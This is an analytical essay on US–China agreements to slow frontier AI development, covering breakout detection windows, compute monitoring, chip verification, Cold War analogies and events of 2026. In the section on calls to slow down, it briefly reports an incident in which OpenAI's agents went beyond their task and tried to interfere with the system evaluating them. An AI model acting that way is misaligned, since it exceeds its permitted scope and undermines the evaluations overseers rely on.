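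A threat to destroy chip factories would be far more dangerous than an export ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* classes attacks on supply chains as an extreme form of sabotage. Destroying the factories could damage the economies of states that had kept to the agreement, and the host country might treat it as an act of war.

### Rewards and resilience

Members can also reward states for staying. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists rewards and reassurance alongside denial and punishment as ways to avert attacks on AI projects. States could, for instance, share technology or open their projects to one another. In RAND's repeated model, an extra payoff of 0.43 a round for mutual restraint would sustain the agreement at *p* = 0.3, as would sanctions of the same size. Members must keep providing rewards as long as everyone complies, whereas they impose sanctions only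 if someone defects. But rewards carry little risk of war, and withdrawing them punishes a defector without an attack.

States could also reduce the harm they would suffer if another state defected. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

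Resilience raises S, the payoff to a state that holds back while another races. A resilient state has less need to trust its rivals and less reason to attack at the first sign of cheating. But the same measures make sabotage harder, so a state whose data centres can survive an attack will also be harder to stop if it defects.

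## How quickly must a coalition detect a secret programme?

Racing, sabotage, sanctions and chip bans deter a defector only if the other members discover the defection in time. A breakout is a secret advance by one party to an agreement while the others hold back. The response window is the time the others have to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how long this window is, how it changes during a pause, and whether states would pay for enough monitoring to detect a breakout within it.

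### How long a halted lead lasts

In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, also closes a fixed share δ of the gap between them each month. If the gap is G, the follower's capability grows by *a* + δG per month.

When the leader halts, everything the follower gains comes off the gap, so dG/dt = −*a* − δG. If the gap is G₀ at the time of the halt, then after *t* months it is:

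(G₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δt) − *a*/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δG₀/*a*

The ratio *u* compares the follower's gains from diffusion with those from its own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 29.5 units, *a* is 1 and δ is 0.132. The follower starts at 4.9 units a month and would close the gap in six months at that speed, but diffusion fades as there is less left to copy. The follower covers about 20 units in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, slowing to 1 unit a month by the end. A leader with a six-month lead can therefore halt for 12 months before the follower catches up.

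Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated that they are consistent if diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If diffusion contributed nothing, the follower would catch up in six months.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. At the same capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader could keep ahead of it by using about 0.9% of its compute to make AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it hardly any time to respond if the follower sped up.

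### What each kind of pause achieves

In Gan's simulations, the main benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. The leader can pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length cuts the risk to 27%, but a mutual pause can continue, and after 36 months the risk is down to 2.3%.

If the follower goes on to finish the race after the leader has won, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk only slightly, from 99% when both race to 94%.

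Some forms of restraint by one country do more harm than good. A monthly limit on the risk the leading country takes lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up and adds a second dangerous project.

### How much detection deters a breakout

Gan derives the four payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two states split equally unless one races alone. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if neither races, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

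- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race if neither can monitor the other. Monitoring can deter defection because a state that discovers a breakout in time can resume racing, which leaves the defector with the mutual-racing payoff P instead of the temptation payoff T. The threat to resume racing is credible because the betrayed state gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

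Let *q* be the chance of detection within the response window. A breakout is then worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* on average. This equals the 2.5 from compliance when *q* is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Such a low chance is enough to cancel the advantage of a breakout because a defector loses 1.5 if the other state catches it and gains only 0.7 if it escapes detection.

A state that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That is poor protection against a government that wants control more than Gan assumes, or that overestimates its ability to hide. If T were 10 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the coalition would need an 83% chance of detection.

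Monitoring also costs money. In the model, inspectors would discover an active breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, and each state pays 27*m*. The chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance of discovery within a 12-month window requires an *m* of 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Each state pays 0.86 for this and is left with 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from a race.

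Neither state will give up more than 1.5 of its payoff, the difference between R and P, because beyond that it would rather race. This caps *m* at 0.056. Keeping a breakout's chance of success down to 10% would require an *m* of 0.19, which would reduce a state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The cap makes this agreement fragile if a defector could dominate the others. With a 12-month window and the other payoffs unchanged, an agreement can't begin once T passes about 3.9. If a successful breakout would be worth far more than this, an agreement is possible only with much cheaper monitoring, a longer window or a worse outcome from racing.

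### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, the two countries in Gan's model stop making AI more capable but keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after a year. If the follower breaks out in the second year, it starts from the same gap as on the first day but closes it in less time.

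| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A state will stay in the agreement only while the value in the last column exceeds its payoff from mutual racing, which is 1.0. The two values are equal at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, inspectors could still catch a defector often enough to deter it, but neither state would pay for the inspections.

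Two governments watching only each other's AI models would see no change, because the capability gap stays the same throughout. A fixed inspection standard could also fail even if inspectors met it. Suppose inspectors promise to find any secret programme within a year, and the follower starts one at month 12. They find it ten months later, within the deadline but more than a month after the follower overtook the leader.

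The date on which the agreement fails depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If the cost doubles, no agreement is possible. The agreement fails after month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a secret one is discovered, or compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

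States could also make the agreement last longer by making it more valuable. Gan considers a rule, checked by inspectors, that the follower must do as much safety research as the leader. In his simulations, this cuts the risk during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. T stays at 3.2, because a defector goes back to its old safety programme. States then have more to lose and less to gain from a breakout, so they need less monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

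### When the rivals are closer together

The leader has much of its time to respond because diffusion fades as the follower catches up, which slows the follower down. A follower with more compute of its own slows down less. In the table, the follower's lag is fixed at six months and its compute increases, assuming that both countries devote the same share of their compute to research.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Window at the start | Agreement lasts until |
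|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | Never begins |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never begins |

In the first row, Gan's main example, the follower is far weaker than China. China has about a fifth of the compute that American firms have, which puts it close to the 18% row, where an agreement would last less than three months with these payoffs. The lead may also be shorter than six months. If it were three months and diffusion still provided 80% of the follower's progress, the window would start at about six months, already less than the 6.9 months an agreement needs.

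Cheaper monitoring makes the most difference between rivals like these. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable detection window would fall to 3.4 months, so even a follower with as much compute as the leader could begin an agreement.

If the two countries start with equal capability, a breakout puts the defector ahead on the first day. Whether an agreement can begin, and how long it lasts, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can begin. If it takes 12 months, an agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Gan also notes that the leader could break out. His main example gives the follower a constant 12 months to respond, but if that period shrinks too, the agreement again ends at month 12.4.

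### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and the figure for the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any of the dates. As long as compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a later breakout takes less time.

The calculation also treats a breakout as decisive as soon as the follower passes the frozen leader, but in Gan's own calibration, passing the leader isn't enough to win the race. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day, and the leader, noticing nothing, waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes it, but then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. A breakout by this follower would be decisive only if it could use its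 temporary lead to do lasting damage, for instance with a cyberattack on the leader's project.

A greater danger doesn't always help the agreement either. When Gan replaces the risks in the game with those from his simulations, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed pause, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is empty. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement's drawbacks still become too great after month 10.4. If the risk from a single country developing AI at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat works from the start, but avoiding a race brings so little benefit that the agreement fails almost at once.

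The model leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder. Its states also play only one round of decisions, so they can't renew the agreement or punish a defector later. The prospect of renewing the agreement would probably make cooperation easier.

### If compute stopped growing too

The window shrinks only because compute grows. If compute stayed constant, Gan's equation with his own values would give the follower a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date. That is more than twice the 6.9 months needed, so the agreement in his main example would no longer expire.

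A cap on compute would not sustain every agreement. Under a cap, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would always need about five months to catch up, which is still too short for the agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, the agreement could continue indefinitely with a cap, but would fail after about five months if compute kept growing.

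Better methods could undo part of this benefit. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. If methods improved threefold a year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, existing chips would become more useful almost as fast as new chips would have added compute. A cap on chips therefore works best together with limits on research.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would hold back software improvements from about 2030 while the world kept adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks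 in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also use all the dangerous methods that researchers had published but the agreement had banned.

At that speed, even a few days' delay in detecting a breakout could be too long. Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres, and on chips that run only while they receive encrypted permission from the rival. Forethought doubts that the wronged side would use these powers. If the United States defected, China would have to choose between racing and a response that left both countries without their data centres. The United States might already have copied its best model elsewhere. China's compute would also fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, because most chips outside the scheme are American. And since a defector could quickly rebuild, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots,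 which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought's alternative is to cap hardware first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This has two drawbacks. More compute allows larger models that reason in readable text, which are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. A secret project could also steal new software more easily than new chips. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with the cap because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres and factories that were already making money.

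### How inspectors could check compliance

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Under an AI agreement, inspectors have to confirm that a state uses its declared data centres only as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. Confirming that there are no undeclared data centres is harder because it means proving a negative, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the main challenges.

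Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A more advanced option is for each chip to report its own location, which would reduce the number of visits.

Large undeclared sites are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that outsiders can follow their construction from space. For smaller sites, inspectors can trace chips from the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten, the designers of Plan A expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding the giant data centres and then by following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's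 *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this with how governments have long regulated ordinary goods such as eggs and milk.

The other 1.5% is the hard part, and nobody has tested the estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the plan's designers disagreed about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

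Inspectors don't have to be certain of finding a secret project. In Gan's main example, they need about a 3% chance of finding it each month at the start of the pause, and 6% or 7% by month 24. National intelligence agencies would add to the inspectors' chance. The required chance would be much higher if a breakout took weeks instead of months.

### Chips that report on themselves

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor could prove specific claims about the chip's past work, for example that the chip had not taken part in a forbidden training run, without disclosing anything else.

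Rival states would have to trust the security processor's design. American intelligence has been suspected of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards, and China might expect similar weaknesses in an American processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own version, and that every device could contain both and lock itself if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

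States would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance rises to over 99% for 5,000 devices but is only about 10% for 100. A hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model, but a thief trying to copy an existing model out of a secure data centre might need only one.

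Existing chips have no such processor, so inspectors would still have to count and watch them. A state might also claim to have lost new chips in transit when it had moved them to a secret site. If each chip needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working, the other members could let the missing chips' licences expire.

### Which design gives a defector the smallest head start

The same hardware could support a verification-based agreement, in which chips can do any work but report what they have done, or a ruleset-based agreement, in which chips block forbidden work.

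Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare restraint with defection. Mutual restraint is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d* and the first defector otherwise wins with probability *q*, then defecting is worth W(1 − *d*)*q*. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. When W is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, a state will stay in unless defecting first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. When W is 2, the limit falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% chance in an even race. An agreement's design therefore matters most when states value victory highly.

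Aarne and Petrie think that chips that block forbidden work would usually give a defector a larger head start than a verification-based agreement would. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could race while its rivals' chips remained locked. If the rules expired every few months unless all the major states signed an update, the defector could also shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. Under a verification-based agreement, the other states can start racing as soon as they detect a breakout, which keeps the defector's chance of winning closer to 50%.

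A verification-based agreement leaves chips unrestricted, so they could be used for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed. If breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, detection would come too late, and only chips that blocked violations would help. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that it didn't seem plausible at the time that such a short violation would be enough. But Forethought's estimates imply that an intelligence explosion could take less than a day by 2040 if compute kept growing under Plan A. The best chip design therefore depends on whether the agreement also limits compute. With a cap, members would have months to respond, and chips that only report violations could be enough.

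### When inspection exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control agreements are uncommon mainly because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Secrecy alone doesn't explain why agreements are so uncommon, since a state that wants to prove its compliance can always let the other side look. But inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state information it could use to attack or outbuild the other. In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat, but no level of monitoring satisfies both sides when inspections reveal too much else.

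Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

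Satellites can see a large data centre, just as they can see a warship. The work inside is much harder to monitor from a distance, because a forbidden training run may look like an ordinary commercial one. Inspectors inside the building might learn about the owner's methods, security or military projects. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, another advantage of capping compute is that states should find it easier to agree on limits to the number and size of data centres than on limits to what happens inside them.

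Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up but not the secrets it exposes. Suppose each state also loses 0.5 in exposed secrets by admitting inspectors, whatever it does afterwards. Each would then give up at most 1.0 in resources for monitoring, and the window would have to be at least 10.3 months. The agreement in his main example would fail before month 6 instead of after month 18.9.

Chips that prove single claims could reduce this loss, because an inspector would learn only whether each claim was true. Plan A would instead make research public. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the case: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Publication would mainly disadvantage the leader. Forethought expects China to catch up with American methods under Plan A, and in Gan's model a smaller lead means a shorter response window.

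A state may accept more or less exposure as its politics change. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can open the way to arms control. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Inspections may also show each state how far its rival has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge could make a race more or less dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend that model by adding luck, so the state with the better combination of capability and speed doesn't always win. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely.

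As in the earlier model, states can be careful when they discover a wide gap, but cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. When the model includes luck, public information makes the race more dangerous overall only if the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own.

The missile race of the 1950s shows the harm that secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. The United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. With the first satellites, however, learning of a rival's progress sped up the race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American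 programme as urgent until the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how close the rivals were. The United States then hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

If superintelligence would give the winner lasting control, the race to build it is highly decisive, and the United States and China are probably close in that race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information is most dangerous under these conditions, and Gan's response window is also shortest. The same conditions complicate Fudenberg and Koh's advice that developers should commit to revealing their internal progress. That information would help keep a working agreement in place, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides would begin the race knowing they were close. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each state had kept to the limits, not how capable its best system was.

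## How have states and AI companies behaved so far?

States' conduct only sometimes shows whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both games, so it doesn't show which one two states are in. A state that races even though it is sure its rival is holding back acts as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that stops once it has good evidence that its rival has stopped acts as it would in a stag hunt. Holding back while knowing that a rival is racing fits neither game.

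Two Cold War cases also bear on whether a state that gets ahead can dominate the others. One involved a lead that everybody knew about, and the other involved cheating that outsiders couldn't prove.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not come to dominate the world. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing. In June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. The United States responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but made no explicit nuclear threat.

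One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

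American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. The American stockpile was growing fastest when the monopoly ended.

Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but President Truman's government did not try this. A defender of the domination argument can therefore reply that a more ruthless state would have gained more from the same lead. But Harmon's estimates suggest that even a ruthless state would have had to fight a long war.

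The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence about the size of T than about the order of the payoffs, because the Soviet Union never held back. Stalin put his secret police chief in charge of a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. The two states came closest to restraint with the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out later. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Distrustful states in a stag hunt would do this, but so would two states that both meant to cheat.

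Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that if the Americans had stopped work on theirs, Stalin and other Soviet leaders would have seen either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. Suspecting a trick fits a stag hunt, while exploiting a rival's weakness fits a prisoner's dilemma.

An AI lead could be more dangerous than the nuclear one in two ways. AI already speeds up AI research, whereas a bomb doesn't help to build the next bomb. A state with a large lead in AI could also use it every day in industry, espionage and cyberattacks without starting a war, while a government that chose not to use the bomb in war got little else from it. But today's main rivals are harder to coerce than Stalin was in 1945, because they have a nuclear deterrent and the Soviet Union then did not.

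### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The second case is closer to a breakout. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that held the treaty's official texts, yet while it was joining, it began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the programme was inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By most estimates, it employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

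The treaty had no inspectors, and outsiders took years to establish what was happening. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The first senior insider to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after the treaty was signed.

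In Gan's model of AI, a defector that went undetected for this long would have passed its rivals many times over. But the Soviet Union gained very little from cheating. Its rivals could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it couldn't deter anyone with a weapon it had to keep secret. The programme was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

The two superpowers seem to have been playing different games. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers thought they added little to the nuclear arsenal and feared that poorer states would copy them. The United States did not restart its offensive programme after 1980, when it said publicly that it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Washington apparently preferred S to P and was better off holding back whatever Moscow did, which fits neither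 a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States had stopped, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. However, many of the people running the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, has written that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons work. If the Soviet leadership also believed that the Americans were cheating, the Soviet Union may have been in a stag hunt and wrong about its partner, a mistake that inspections could have corrected.

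The case is reassuring about AI only to the extent that a secret AI programme would be as useless to its owner. Unlike anthrax, AI could earn money and help design better AI. If a secret AI programme could become decisive within a year, even a tenth of the time the West needed here would be too long for a coalition. AI programmes should be easier to detect, though, as long as training needs giant data centres, whereas a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory.

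### Calls to slow down

People inside AI companies have begun to ask openly for restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for a way to slow development. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier".

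According to Wagman's summary, Amodei pointed to AI's growing role in AI development, and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. He proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Wagman considers the worldwide step the hardest and thinks the other two may depend on it. She adds that it is reasonable to ask whether a leading company's call for a slower race also serves its competitive interests.

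Two of Amodei's main rivals, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said they agreed with him, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese government was much less receptive. Asked about the calls on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

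These statements are weak evidence about the payoffs. Even in a stag hunt, a state does better if its rival holds back, whether it plans to hold back itself or to race, so it has a reason to praise restraint and promise it in either case. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in games with this structure, a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate if a player who planned to break it would also have made it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the motive to make false promises is even stronger.

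Altman and Musk may well have meant what they said. A chief executive who wants everyone to slow down but expects the others to continue will call for restraint and keep building, as will one who hopes to gain ground while the others hesitate.

The employees and Coxon had less to gain from a false promise. Their actions suggest that many people who know the technology well prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But both games include that preference (R above P), so it doesn't distinguish between them. Employees also don't set their companies' pace. Resigning is a large personal sacrifice, and it slows the company very little if the company can hire a replacement.

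### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The governments' own conduct matters more. American and Chinese teams discussed AI before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The visit produced two agreements on AI, and the official accounts of them match closely.

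The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists both, with the next round of talks in November. The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Xinhua's account still uses "artificial intelligence".

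Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. It isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Some analysts were more positive, and valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

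A channel of this kind is worth having in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because even two states racing at full speed don't want to mistake an accident for an attack. It could do more in a stag hunt, but only if the two sides used it to exchange information that a cheating state would want to hide.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

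Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. After the meeting, Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

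China's published account is vaguer and records no agreement about military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

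Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and he was probably right, because a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. If so, holding back is each state's best choice whatever the other does, and this part of the relationship is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. The understanding is therefore weak evidence of whether the two would agree to slow development, which each might regret doing alone.

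American policy has been to race in developing AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. The chip restrictions are stronger evidence than his words because they cost American companies sales. They don't show whether Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would race even if China stopped, because a state that would gladly stop if China did would also try to stay ahead until then.

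Chinese officials speak more warmly of restraint, but China hasn't offered any either. After Xi's visit to Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), but he was describing the relationship in general. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still lets them buy, because China is trying to build its own supply. Beijing has good commercial reasons to do that, and a domestic supply would also leave China less exposed if other states tried to enforce an agreement by cutting off its chips.

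The most direct test of Beijing's position came on 8 December, when a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China agreed with Amodei. The reporter said he opposed a pause by the American industry alone, but would want everyone to act if a pause could be global, verifiable and include China. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China had noted the remarks. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) reports that she said timely measures were needed against loss of control, and that China supported talks at the United Nations towards a framework with broad consensus.

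She neither accepted nor refused the idea. Her answer took the danger more seriously than Guo's had in September, and it left room for negotiation. But it committed China to nothing, and seeking broad consensus at the United Nations could take many years. A government that preferred mutual cooperation, as in a stag hunt, but doubted Washington's intentions might answer this way, and so might one that hoped to race while others talked. An offer to admit inspectors would be more informative, because a state that planned to cheat would have more to lose by making it.

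Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Anthropic's delay

One company, Anthropic, has slowed some of its own work. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

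The 14-day wait is short, but it delays the feedback that could make a lead compound, in which each new model speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay. This is presumably in part because Anthropic's other research continues, as does everyone else's.

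No rival appears to have matched the delay in its first week, but one may still do so, since rescheduling a large training run would take longer than that.

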